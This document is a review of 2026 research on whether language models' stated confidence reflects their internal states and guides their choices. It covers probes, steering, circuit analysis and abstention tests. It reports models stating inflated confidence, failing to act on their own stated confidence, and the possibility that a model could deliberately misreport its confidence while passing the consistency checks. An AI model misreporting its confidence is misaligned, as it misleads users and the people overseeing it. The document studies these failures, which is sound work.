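A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At every token, each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. The usual probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

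$$\hat{p} = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the list of activations at one layer and one token. Training sets the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$ without changing the language model. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the prediction rises as the activations move in that direction.

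A researcher using a probe has to choose a prompt, a token and a layer. A probe that reads the last token of the prompt, before the model answers, can only estimate how often the model gets such a question right. A probe that reads a token after the answer can also pick up signs that this particular answer is wrong. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) compared the two kinds of probe on five open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The probes that read activations after the answer had lower calibration error through most of the network. Calibration was usually best around layers 16 to 24 and often got worse in the final layers.

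A probe has thousands of weights and sometimes only about a thousand training examples, so it can fit chance patterns in its training set. Researchers therefore choose which layer to probe using one set of held-out questions and report results on another. They also retrain the probe on shuffled labels, which should lower its AUROC to 0.5.

Leakage, where the activations already reflect the model's answer, is harder to catch. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) reports that an early version of its software kept recording after the prompt ended, so the activations included the model's output. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) found that one model often drafted its answer while still reasoning. Only 423 of that model's 2,960 test answers allowed a clean comparison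 between the probe and the stated confidence.

### The label decides what the probe finds

The researcher also has to choose the label, the quantity the probe learns to predict. Suppose one feature of a network's activations tracks whether a question is about a famous subject, and another tracks how formal the prompt is. The model answers questions about famous subjects correctly more often, but its stated confidence depends only on the prompt's formality. A probe trained to predict correctness will then rely on the fame feature, while one trained to predict stated confidence will rely on the formality feature, and both will pass a test on held-out data.

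The correctness probe has found information that predicts accuracy, but the model may not use that information when it reports its confidence, or for anything else. So a successful probe doesn't show that a state meets Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use. The probe trained on the stated number has found information that correlates with the report, which may be only weakly related to accuracy.

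Probes trained on other labels detect other things. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's repeated answers would disagree. In *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026), Moore, Roberts and colleagues trained probes to predict how uncertain people are about a question, based on the spread of people's answers and how long they took to respond. Human uncertainty was easier to detect in the models' activations than in their output probabilities. Although the method is the same, these probes don't read the model's own confidence.

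Most studies train probes to predict whether an answer is correct. Kale's best correctness probes had a lower ECE than the models' stated confidence, by 0.17 to 0.20 on factual and logical questions and by 0.01 to 0.06 on maths. The probes' AUROC was 0.05 to 0.15 higher. The gains show that the activations contain information about accuracy that the stated numbers lack. However, the probes were trained on about a thousand graded answers in each domain, and nobody used those grades to adjust the stated numbers.

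### One direction for accuracy, another for the report

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trained probes to predict a model's accuracy and its stated confidence, and compared the two. They used Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One prompt asked the model only to solve a problem, and another asked it only to rate its confidence that it could. The accuracy label was the share of 50 attempts that the model got right. The probes used the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, before any answer.

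On held-out questions for Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe reached an $R^2$ of 0.55 and the stated-confidence probe 0.85, where $R^2$ is the share of the variation that a probe explains. The stated-confidence probe had the easier task, since it read the network just before the model output its confidence number.

Miao and Ungar then measured the angle between the two sets of weights:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{\mathbf{w}_{\text{acc}}\cdot\mathbf{w}_{\text{conf}}}{\lVert\mathbf{w}_{\text{acc}}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{w}_{\text{conf}}\rVert}$$

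A cosine of 1 means the directions are the same, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they are opposite. The cosine stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model represents how likely it is to be right separately from its stated confidence.

The cosine alone is weak evidence for this. Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 activations per token, and two random directions in a space that large usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. Probes at right angles can also make similar predictions. For example, if two activations have a correlation of 0.9 and each probe reads a different one, the probes' predictions also have a correlation of 0.9. The comparison also changed the prompt as well as the label.

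The paper's appendix has better evidence. Removing the ten directions that best predicted accuracy left the stated-confidence probe with 96 to 99% of its original $R^2$. Removing the ten that best predicted stated confidence left the accuracy probe with 72 to 96%. The directions for one quantity never explained more than about 6% of the variation in the other. The directions for stated confidence and accuracy are therefore mostly separate in this model. Some separation is expected, because if a model's stated confidence barely follows its accuracy, good probes for the two can't make the same predictions.

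The relationship between the confidence and accuracy directions also changed with the prompt. For this comparison, Miao and Ungar defined each direction as a difference between averages, such as the average activations for high-confidence cases minus those for low-confidence cases. The cosine between the two directions was as high as +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, and as low as −0.63 when it had to rate its confidence and solve the problem in one response. Miao and Ungar call this reversal "reasoning contamination", but that name is doubtful because the paper says that the activations come from the end of the prompt, before the model has reasoned about anything. The combined prompt also asks for the rating before the solution. The reversal seems to come from the request to do both tasks.

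### Which direction the steering tested

Finding a direction doesn't show that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers add the direction to the activations while the model is running (called steering) and see whether the output changes.

Miao and Ungar built their steering direction from stated confidence. They asked each question in 11 versions, each with a different note about how cautious or confident to be. They subtracted the average activations for low ratings from those for high ratings, then averaged the differences over questions. Adding this direction raised Llama's average confidence rating on maths problems from 45% to 86%, and subtracting it lowered the rating to 18%. A direction built only from maths problems also worked on other subjects, although its effect on Qwen was small. These results show that the direction affects the report, but the direction may partly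 represent following an instruction to sound cautious, since the notes told the model how confident to be.

They then used steering to correct the reports, in three steps:

1. The accuracy probe predicts how often the model will get the question right. Suppose it predicts 40%.
2. A curve fitted to other questions gives the steering strength at which the average stated confidence is 40%.
3. The model rates its confidence 50 times at that strength, and the average becomes the report.

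On maths problems, ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. Miao and Ungar conclude that the models' miscalibration is "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit".

The experiment doesn't establish that the accuracy probe's prediction is the model's own confidence, because the researchers steered only the stated-confidence direction and used the probe just to set a target. A different model, or a table of how often the model had got each question right in the past, could have set the target equally well. Printing the probe's prediction would have given the user much the same number without steering. The corrected reports are more accurate, but they are more sincere only if the probe's prediction is the model's own confidence.

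Two studies that did steer along correctness directions found little effect. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested seven ways of choosing the direction in models that pass their activations through the same layers repeatedly. None consistently changed how often the model succeeded on held-out questions, though the evaluations were small. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) reports that probes could read correctness in six code-writing models, but that steering did not reliably improve their performance. Both studies measured task performance, so they leave open whether the correctness direction affects stated confidence. A direct test would add Miao and Ungar's accuracy direction and check whether the model's confidence ratings change.

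### Equal ranking with different calibration

Sarfati and colleagues, from the interpretability company Goodfire and the forecasting company Eternis, studied an 8-billion-parameter Eternis model that reads news articles, predicts an event and states a probability that its prediction is right. They tried probes at all 36 layers and at seven points in the model's reasoning. The probe they chose uses the activations at layer 21 near the end of the reasoning, and also how activations vary together across tokens. They tested it on 3,020 forecasts about 302 held-out questions.

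| | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.044 | 0.756 |
| Stated probability | 0.093 | 0.758 |

The probe was better calibrated than the model's stated confidence but no better at ranking right forecasts above wrong ones. The model was right 70% of the time when it stated a confidence of about 0.93, and 44% of the time when it stated about 0.75. Replacing 0.93 with 0.70 and 0.75 with 0.44 would remove much of the calibration error and leave the ranking unchanged.

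The probe had already learned this kind of adjustment in training. Its penalty was $-\log \hat{p}$ for a right forecast and $-\log(1-\hat{p})$ for a wrong one, a proper scoring rule that pushed its predictions toward the actual frequencies. A fair comparison would adjust the stated probabilities using the same training data. This result mainly shows that the stated numbers are on the wrong scale, and it is no evidence that the network contains a better judgment than it reports. The probe and the stated probability could still contain different information, since they could have equal AUROC while ranking different forecasts correctly.

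Their results for two general-purpose GLM models are stronger evidence that the network contains information about correctness that stated confidence leaves out. For GLM-4.5-Air, the AUROC was 0.783 for the probe and 0.691 for stated confidence. After they removed responses that gave away a probability during the reasoning, the probe's AUROC was still 0.11 higher. For the smaller GLM-4.7-Flash, the difference on the remaining responses was 0.055, with a margin of error that included zero. For a model trained to state calibrated confidence, the probe ranked answers to maths problems better than any alternative, but adjusted stated confidence had a slightly lower ECE (0.125 against 0.143).

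It is also unclear what the forecasting probe detects. Probes applied at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, reached an AUROC of about 0.76. The forecaster was right 86 to 94% of the time when the articles in its prompt contained the answer, and 26 to 33% of the time when they didn't. A probe that detected only whether the articles contained the answer would therefore predict accuracy well without detecting any self-assessment by the model.

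Sarfati and colleagues also tested whether the probe's prediction and the stated probability change together when an article is added to or removed from the prompt. The two moved in the same direction in 84% of cases, and the sizes of the changes had a rank correlation of 0.57. The signal the probe reads therefore responds to much of the same evidence as the report. This doesn't show that the report depends on that signal, because the article could affect each separately.

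### Where the stated number comes from

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) worked backwards from a model's reported confidence to how the network computes it. They mainly studied the company's open model Gemma 3 27B. They showed the model a trivia question with the answer it had given earlier, then asked it to choose one of ten levels of confidence.

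A line break follows the answer in the prompt, and the request for a confidence level comes after it. Each token in these models can draw only on earlier tokens, so the activations at the line break can't depend on the request. If changing them changes the stated confidence in a systematic way, the model must have computed something about its confidence before the request. Kumaran and colleagues changed them in five ways:

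| Intervention | What they did | Effect on stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Added or subtracted the difference between high- and low-confidence activations at the line break | Rose or fell accordingly, most strongly at layers 21–25 of 62 |
| Patching | Blanked out the answer, then restored the original activations at the line break | Regained about 24% of the loss |
| Noising | Replaced the activations at the line break with an average | Partly disrupted |
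| Swapping | Copied the line-break activations from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, and the reverse | Moved toward the level of the question copied from |
| Blocking | Stopped the last token of the prompt from reading the line break | Changed in about 21% of cases, against about 10% for a control token |

Steering, patching, noising and swapping had little or no effect at the token just after the line break. They worked at the last token of the prompt, but in later layers. Blocking attention from that last token to the question and answer had no more effect than the control. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates its answer as it finishes writing it, stores the result at the line break and retrieves it when asked.

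The swaps are the most convincing evidence because the direction of the change depended on the confidence level of the other question. If the line break held only the content of the answer, activations from another question would cause the same disruption whatever the confidence level. The steering experiment also controlled for accuracy by comparing high- and low-confidence cases that the model answered correctly.

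This route explains only part of the report. Restoring the line break recovered about a quarter of the lost confidence. Blocking the direct route had an effect only when the prompt was very short; in a longer prompt, the information could also travel through the tokens in between. In the reasoning model Magistral Small, averaging the activations at the line break had no effect, apparently because the reasoning contained the same information. Kumaran and colleagues call storage and retrieval the dominant route but not the only one.

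The stored state contains information beyond the token probabilities. Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and the activations at the line break explained a further 38%. So the weak correlation Zhang and colleagues found between ratings and token probabilities needn't mean that the ratings are arbitrary, because they may reflect a different internal state.

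The study also shows that a probe can mislead when used alone, because information can be present at a place in the network where the report doesn't depend on it. Probes could decode both correctness and stated confidence at tokens where interventions had no effect.

### A circuit that raises the number

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a network that make it state high confidence in wrong answers. They studied two instruction-trained models with 3 billion parameters, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family. Each model answered a factual question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. They measured its leaning toward high numbers, before it output any, as

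$$D = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{k\in H} x_k - \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{k\in L} x_k$$

where $x_k$ is the final-layer score for the first token of number $k$, $H$ is a set of numbers from 70 to 99 and $L$ is a set from 0 to 30.

For each wrong answer, they made a second prompt that replaced it with the true answer, as though the model had given that answer. They kept only the cases where this replacement sharply lowered $D$. They then estimated how much each connection in the network contributed to the difference between the two prompts. Disabling the 3,000 most important connections, under 0.6% of the total, removed 74 to 79% of $D$. The important parts of the network were mostly in the middle and later layers, and were largely the same across three sets of questions.

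It may seem odd that the true answer lowered confidence. Zhao and colleagues tested whether the truth had anything to do with it by inserting other answers into the Qwen model's prompts. One question asked for a man's occupation, and the model had answered "architect":

| Inserted answer | Example | Average change in D |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | politician | −8.50 |
| True answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 |
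| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated phrase of similar length | board game | −8.68 |

All four lowered confidence by about the same amount and pointed to much the same parts of the network. Confidence fell because the answer wasn't the model's own. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the circuit raises confidence in whatever answer the model has given, largely regardless of whether it is correct.

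That conclusion applies to the circuit, not the whole model, because the researchers had selected cases in which the truth lowered confidence. In other cases the truth raised it. When they repeated the search on those cases, none of the ten most important parts were among the original ten. So the model may also have a pathway that responds to correctness, but this study didn't examine it closely.

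Steering ten parts of the circuit reduced overconfidence. On PopQA, the best setting lowered ECE from 0.492 to 0.111 for Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.020 for Llama. But lowering every confidence rating will improve the ECE of a badly overconfident model. When Zhao and colleagues raised Llama's steering strength from 0.5 to 0.6, ECE fell from 0.063 to 0.020, but the Brier score worsened from 0.146 to 0.161. This suggests that the stronger steering made the ratings worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Platt scaling, a standard formula for adjusting confidence ratings, achieved an ECE of 0.008 on held-out questions. Zhao and colleagues present their method as evidence about the mechanism and don't claim that it calibrates better.

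### Whether the two accounts conflict

Kumaran and colleagues describe a sophisticated self-evaluation, while Zhao and colleagues describe a push toward high numbers whether or not the answer is correct. These findings are compatible because they concern different stages. Kumaran and colleagues found an evaluation stored just after the answer. Zhao and colleagues measured and changed activations at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to output its rating. A model could retrieve a stored evaluation and then add a roughly constant amount to it, so that its reports would vary with the evaluation but still be too high. Zhao and colleagues describe their circuit as one part of a larger system for estimating confidence.

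The interpretations are harder to reconcile. Kumaran and colleagues interpret the stored state as an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. But their prompts always contained the model's own answer, so the state could instead represent how strongly the model is committed to that answer. Commitment would still predict accuracy to some extent, because a model tends to be right more often when it strongly favours one answer. Inserting other answers, as Zhao and colleagues did, and measuring the activations at the line break would help distinguish the two explanations.

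*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) built directions for stated confidence and for token probability from Gemma 4 31B's activations just after the answer. It then removed what the two directions had in common and steered the model with each remainder to test whether each had an effect of its own. Miao and Ungar's accuracy direction still needs this kind of control.

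On either interpretation, a report based on the stored state is sincere relative to that state. It can still be inaccurate, either because the state predicts correctness poorly or because a later stage inflates the reported confidence. Rescaling the number can correct a constant inflation, but it can't add information that the stored state lacks.

### How far probe findings carry over

Ghosh and colleagues tested how much confidence measurements depend on the layer and the prompt. They registered their hypotheses in advance and used five Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters on factual and mathematical questions. Their probes predicted whether ten sampled answers to a question would disagree more than usual, so the results apply directly to measures of consistency but only indirectly to probes for correctness.

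The meaning of a probe's result depended heavily on its layer. In nine of 11 tests on factual questions, a probe reached an AUROC of 0.65 by 5% of the way through the network. A simple classifier that saw only which words were in the question matched or beat the early probe in nine of the 11 tests, so the early probes may have learned that certain words go with hard questions, rather than whether the model knows the fact. Deeper layers did contain information beyond the wording, since Ghosh and colleagues included only tests in which a probe at some layer beat the classifier. On mathematical questions, probes first became informative 28% of the way through on average. This comparison of depths comes mostly from a finer analysis that the team designed after seeing its first results.

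Changing the prompt had a more damaging effect on stated confidence. Ratings from 0 to 100 correlated at only 0.13 with ratings on a five-level verbal scale, and about 87% of the numerical ratings were 90 or higher. A probe trained to predict the number may therefore learn something specific to that format. Ghosh and colleagues didn't train a probe on one format and test it on another. Zhao and colleagues repeated their search for the overconfidence circuit with three other wordings of the confidence question, and between six and eight of the ten most important parts stayed the same. The circuit therefore changed less with rewording than the ratings in Ghosh and colleagues' study did with a change of format.

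Correctness probes can also fail when the task changes. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reports that the correctness directions for different tasks are nearly at right angles, and uses this to explain why probes trained on one task fail on another. The failed predictions are needed as evidence because directions far apart can still give similar predictions, as the example of two correlated activations shows. Sarfati and colleagues' forecasting probe did better on new sources of questions, though its ECE rose from 0.044 to 0.064 on sports questions and to 0.140 on questions from Al Jazeera. Before treating a probe's output as the model's internal confidence, a tester should therefore check it on the same prompt and kind of question, and compare it with a classifier given only the wording.

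## Checking stated confidence against the model's own choices

Probes need access to a network's activations and a set of labelled examples, but a tester who can only exchange text with a model can still compare its stated confidence with its choices. Suppose a model reports 60% confidence in an answer. If the report matches its belief, the model should answer when an error loses very few points, and withhold the answer when an error loses ten times as many points as a right answer gains. A model that answers anyway in the second case has either misreported its belief or failed to act on it.

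### Raising the penalty for a wrong answer

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test, called RiskEval. Under the scoring rule in the prompt, the model gains 1 point for a right answer, loses $L$ points for a wrong one and gets 0 for replying "ABSTAIN". The penalty $L$ ranges from 0.1 to 100. By the acceptance rule, the model should answer only if its confidence is at least $L/(1+L)$, which is 0.91 at $L = 10$ and 0.99 at $L = 100$. The model states its confidence in the same response, so the researchers can check each choice against that confidence. At $L = 10$, a model that answers when it says it is 60% sure can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4 points by its own estimate.

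They tested ten models on Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many subjects), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school maths). Stated confidence stayed about the same at every penalty, as it should, since the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right. But the models hardly changed their choices either, and almost never abstained, even at the highest penalties.

Wang and colleagues then ignored the models' choices and applied the acceptance rule to their stated confidence. The table shows results for five of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. Scores are points per question divided by $1+L$.

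| Model | Mean stated confidence | Choices that agree with the rule | Score from the model's choices | Score from applying the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | 26% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 0.76 | 12% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.94 | 49% | −0.790 | −0.369 |

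GPT-5-nano gains the most, but every score in the table is below the 0 that a model would get by abstaining on every question. So the gains come from abstaining more, and they don't show that stated confidence was higher for right answers than for wrong ones. On GPQA Diamond at the same penalties, the best score from applying the rule was only 0.007. On GSM8K, applying the rule slightly lowered GPT-5-nano's score over all penalties, from 0.434 to 0.425. The model's stated confidence there averaged only 0.81, although it got nearly every question right.

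The agreement column can also mislead. Of the five models in the table, Qwen3-Next Thinking agrees with the rule most often, yet its own choices earn the lowest score. Its overconfidence makes it look consistent, because it states such high confidence that the rule often calls for an answer.

Telling models to use their stated confidence when deciding whether to abstain had almost no effect. Wang and colleagues conclude that models have a deep-seated tendency to answer. But both versions of their prompt also asked for the model's "best answer", which may have encouraged this tendency.

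### The threshold behind a model's abstentions

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Their four-phase study used 1,000 factual questions with four options each.

In Phase 1, the model had to pick one of four options. The researchers recorded the token probability of its choice, rescaled to match accuracy on other questions, and asked separately for a confidence rating on a ten-level scale. In Phase 2, they repeated the questions and let the model abstain as a fifth option. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions and answered 69.1% of the rest correctly, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer them all.

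They then fitted a curve that predicts abstention from Phase 1 confidence. Leaving out a small adjustment for the question's difficulty, it is

$$\Pr(\text{abstain}) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{T - c}{\tau}\right)$$

where $c$ is the token-based confidence, $T$ is the level at which the model abstains half the time, and $\tau$ sets how gradual the change is. For GPT-4o, $T$ was about 0.77 and $\tau$ about 0.20. By the acceptance rule, a threshold of 0.77 suits someone for whom an error costs about 3.3 times what a right answer earns. The change is very gradual, though. The curve gives a 73% chance of abstaining at a confidence of 0.57 and still 27% at 0.97.

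Confidence had about ten times the effect on abstention of question difficulty, the topic and wording of the question, or how easily a search could find the answer. But the prompt falsely warned that some questions might have no correct option, so the model may sometimes have abstained because it judged every option wrong rather than because it was unsure.

Phase 3 steered Gemma 3 27B's activations to test whether confidence affects the model's decision to abstain. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when its activations were pushed toward low confidence, and on 7.0% when they were pushed toward high confidence. In a statistical breakdown, a shift of probability from the abstention option to the real answers accounted for 67% of the effect, and a change in how the model turned confidence into a choice accounted for 26%.

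The steering result is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers built the steering direction by comparing cases where a real answer was much more probable than abstaining with cases where the margin was small. Gemma always output its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when abstaining was most probable. The direction therefore partly represents the choice to abstain, and explaining abstention by a shift in the probability of abstaining nearly measures the same thing twice.

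In Phase 4, the prompt told the model to abstain if its confidence was below a given threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it didn't follow the instruction exactly. With confidence in percent, the threshold at which it abstained half the time was roughly

$$T_{50} = 1.80\,c - 97.6$$

A model that followed the instruction would abstain half the time when the threshold equaled its confidence ($T_{50} = c$). At 80% confidence, GPT-4o abstained half the time at a threshold of only 46%. It was too cautious overall, and it weighted its own confidence almost twice as heavily as the instructed threshold.

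Stated confidence also helped predict abstention in all four models, even after accounting for token-based confidence. The two measures correlated at only 0.3 to 0.4. Probes on Gemma's activations just before its answer explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in token-based confidence, and much of what they explained in each was independent of the other. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that both measures are partial readouts of a richer internal state. The activations could instead contain two separate quantities, which would produce the same result.

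### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in their tasks, models and instructions. RiskEval used hard exam questions, many with free-form answers, and the model had to work out the threshold from the penalty. In the four-phase study, abstaining was a numbered option, and the prompt included either an instruction to be cautious or the threshold itself.

Kumaran and colleagues also left out cases that resembled the RiskEval results. They dropped Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained on only 4% of questions in Phase 2. In Phase 4, with the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. They then tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. Selecting models and prompts this way is reasonable for studying how a model decides when it does abstain, but it can't show how often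 models abstain under ordinary instructions.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) varied the prompt's wording and the threshold separately. The main experiment used 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt awarded 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and $t$ for abstaining, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above $t$. At $t = 0.75$, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising $t$ from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points.

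Abstaining on nearly every question can be rational. OLMo 3 declined 483 of 500 questions at $t = 0.5$, and its answers to those questions would have been right only 32% of the time, which is below the threshold. Without the extra line, the models' choices can't be explained by any fixed belief combined with a consistent rule. Raising the threshold made the models abstain slightly less, and on up to 40% of a model's questions, the model declined at one threshold and then answered at a stricter one.

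The two studies are therefore compatible. RiskEval measured how often a model abstains, which depends heavily on the wording of the prompt, while Kumaran and colleagues measured which questions it abstains on, which depends partly on its confidence. Larger models also seem to respond more to the threshold. Moon reports that in a 2026 case study by Kalai and colleagues, four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored worse than if they had always abstained.

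### Predicting the choice better than the truth

A model's stated confidence could agree with its choices and still be a poor guide to whether it is right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, a follow-up by Kumaran, compares the two relationships. The model answers a question and rates its confidence without hearing anything about abstention. In a separate call, it sees its answer again and decides whether to commit to it, which would show it to a fictitious user, or to abstain. The decision–truth gap is

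$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

where the first term measures how well confidence separates the answers the model commits to from those it withholds, and the second is the usual AUROC for right and wrong answers.

Kumaran tested four models without reasoning on two sets of questions. The gap was positive for ratings on the ten-level scale in all eight combinations of model and question set, ranging from 0.05 to 0.26, but close to zero on average for token-based confidence. Four reasoning models, tested on four sets of questions, had a positive gap for stated confidence in 15 of 16 combinations, with a median of 0.16.

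A positive gap doesn't prove that stated confidence contains more than an estimate of correctness. The 0.9/0.5 report from the example of 100 questions is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.74 for correctness. If the model commits to every easy answer and abstains on every hard one, the same report predicts its choices perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. The resulting gap of 0.26 is as large as any of the eight, but it arises only because the model applies a threshold to its confidence.

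The paper uses a residual analysis to rule out this explanation. It treats token-based confidence $m$ as a measure of the evidence for the answer and fits a line that predicts stated confidence $s$ from it:

$$s = \alpha + \beta m + r$$

The residual $r$ is the part of stated confidence that the line doesn't explain. Kumaran argues that if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, $r$ would be noise and would predict neither correctness nor the later choice. But $r$ predicted abstention with a median AUROC of 0.64, while its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, about chance. In several combinations, answers with a lower $r$ were right more often, so $r$ isn't simply information about correctness that token probabilities miss.

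The argument works only if the noise affects the report and not the decision. Suppose the evidence supports two answers equally, at 0.7, but the model misjudges it and is 0.8 confident in one and 0.6 confident in the other. With a threshold of 0.7, it commits to the first answer and withholds the second. The residuals, +0.1 and −0.1, predict both choices and are unrelated to correctness, even though the model has only applied a threshold to its own estimate of correctness. Random noise would probably differ between the two calls, but a stable misjudgement would affect both. The analysis therefore shows that stated confidence and the later choice share something other than the measured evidence, but not whether that is a readiness to commit or a mistaken belief about correctness.

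The analysis is also less informative for reasoning models. Their token probabilities are often close to 1 by the time they answer. Stated confidence also separated right from wrong answers better than token-based confidence in four of the seven combinations where Kumaran could compare the two.

Evidence from inside the network supports a close link between stated confidence and the model's choice. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe on the activations just after the answer, near where the model computes its stated confidence, predicted the later choice with an AUROC of 0.94, while a probe for correctness reached only 0.66. Steering along the part of the stated-confidence direction that doesn't overlap with token-based confidence also changed how often the model abstained. Kumaran built this direction before introducing the option to abstain, so this steering result is better causal evidence than the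 one in the four-phase study.

### Whether readiness to commit counts as a belief

In the rating prompt, the user asks how likely the answer is to be correct. If the model's number instead reflects how ready it is to stand by the answer, it is a faithful measure of that readiness but not of the likelihood the user asked about. Similarly, a doctor who has settled on a treatment might say "I'm 90% sure" and mean only that they have decided.

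Suppose a model's stated confidence reflects its readiness to commit to an answer. If the model also has a separate degree of belief that the answer is right, and its stated confidence differs from that belief, the report is insincere, even without any intent to deceive. If readiness to commit is the only state that guides the model's choices, then on the economists' view, which infers beliefs from choices, that state is its belief, and the report is sincere but inaccurate. Kumaran takes a position close to this, accepting that stated confidence is a kind of confidence but arguing that it is tied more closely to the model's later behaviour than to the truth.

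Changing the penalty for an error could help to show whether stated confidence reflects a belief about correctness or a readiness to commit. The belief shouldn't change when the penalty rises, but the readiness should fall. In RiskEval, stated confidence stayed flat as the penalty rose, but so did the models' willingness to answer, so the result fits both interpretations. A better experiment would use a model that abstains more at higher thresholds, as GPT-4o did, and ask for its confidence after telling it the stakes.

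### When a stated probability can count as a belief

RiskEval assumes that the model's goal is to maximise the points described in the prompt. A model with another goal, such as being helpful, could fail the test while acting sensibly on a sincere belief. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this assumption by testing whether any near-rational agent could hold the stated probabilities as its beliefs and make the same choices. Such an agent can have any goals and tends to choose actions with higher expected value under them, but it may also act partly at random or favour a default.

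They derive two conditions. The first, sufficiency, requires the stated probability to contain everything the agent's choices reveal about the outcome. If $\theta$ is 1 when a patient has a disease and 0 otherwise, $s$ is the stated probability of disease and $a$ is the action, then

$$\Pr(\theta = 1 \mid s, a) = \Pr(\theta = 1 \mid s)$$

Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, and 30 of them have it. The model diagnoses the disease in 40 patients, of whom 20 have it, and rules it out in the other 60, of whom 10 have it. The stated probability is calibrated, but the patients it diagnosed are three times as likely to have the disease as the others. The model's diagnoses therefore use information that its stated probability leaves out.

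This works without knowing the agent's values because those values depend on actions and outcomes, such as missing a case of heart disease, and not on other details of the patient. Those details can therefore affect the choice only by changing the agent's belief. Without this restriction, any behaviour would fit some set of values.

The other condition is monotonicity. As the stated probability of disease rises, the model's choices should shift toward actions that are worth more when the patient is ill. If $q_a(s)$ is the share of cases in which the model takes action $a$, and $d_a$ is how much more that action is worth if the disease is present than if it is absent, then

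$$\sum_a q_a(s)\,d_a$$

should never fall as $s$ rises. The tester doesn't know the values $d_a$, so the test looks for any set of values that would satisfy the condition.

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnostic tasks: heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and of crying in children. They asked for probabilities and decisions in separate conversations. For each decision, a model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

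All 16 combinations of model and task failed the sufficiency test, though often by a small margin. Adding the model's action to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by about 15% on average for Llama, but by only 5 to 6% for the other models. Nine combinations clearly satisfied monotonicity, six were consistent with a weaker form of it, and only Llama on the fever task violated it.

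Noise can cause a sufficiency failure even if the model isn't withholding information. If the stated probability and the action are both noisy readings of the same belief, together they predict the outcome better than the stated probability alone. This is a serious possibility, because Smolin and Wilder found that about half the variation in a model's stated probabilities for a case came from its latest reasoning. Averaging many reports before running the test would reduce the problem.

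Yamin and colleagues prove that if a model meets both conditions, its choices match those of some near-rational agent who believes the stated probabilities. They point out that a sophisticated model could still meet both while deliberately misreporting.

### Telling a poor decision rule from an insincere report

When a model's choices don't match its reported confidence, a tester can check its decision rule by telling it the probability. If it still chooses badly, the report can't be the only problem.

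*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) tested when six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chose to answer or refuse. In one condition, right answers earned nothing and wrong answers lost a point, so a model should always refuse. On GPQA questions, the models refused only 6 to 42% of the time. When the researchers replaced the questions with a pure gamble at the same stakes, the models refused 93 to 99% of the time. The models could weigh gains and losses, but didn't do so reliably while also answering a question and judging their confidence.

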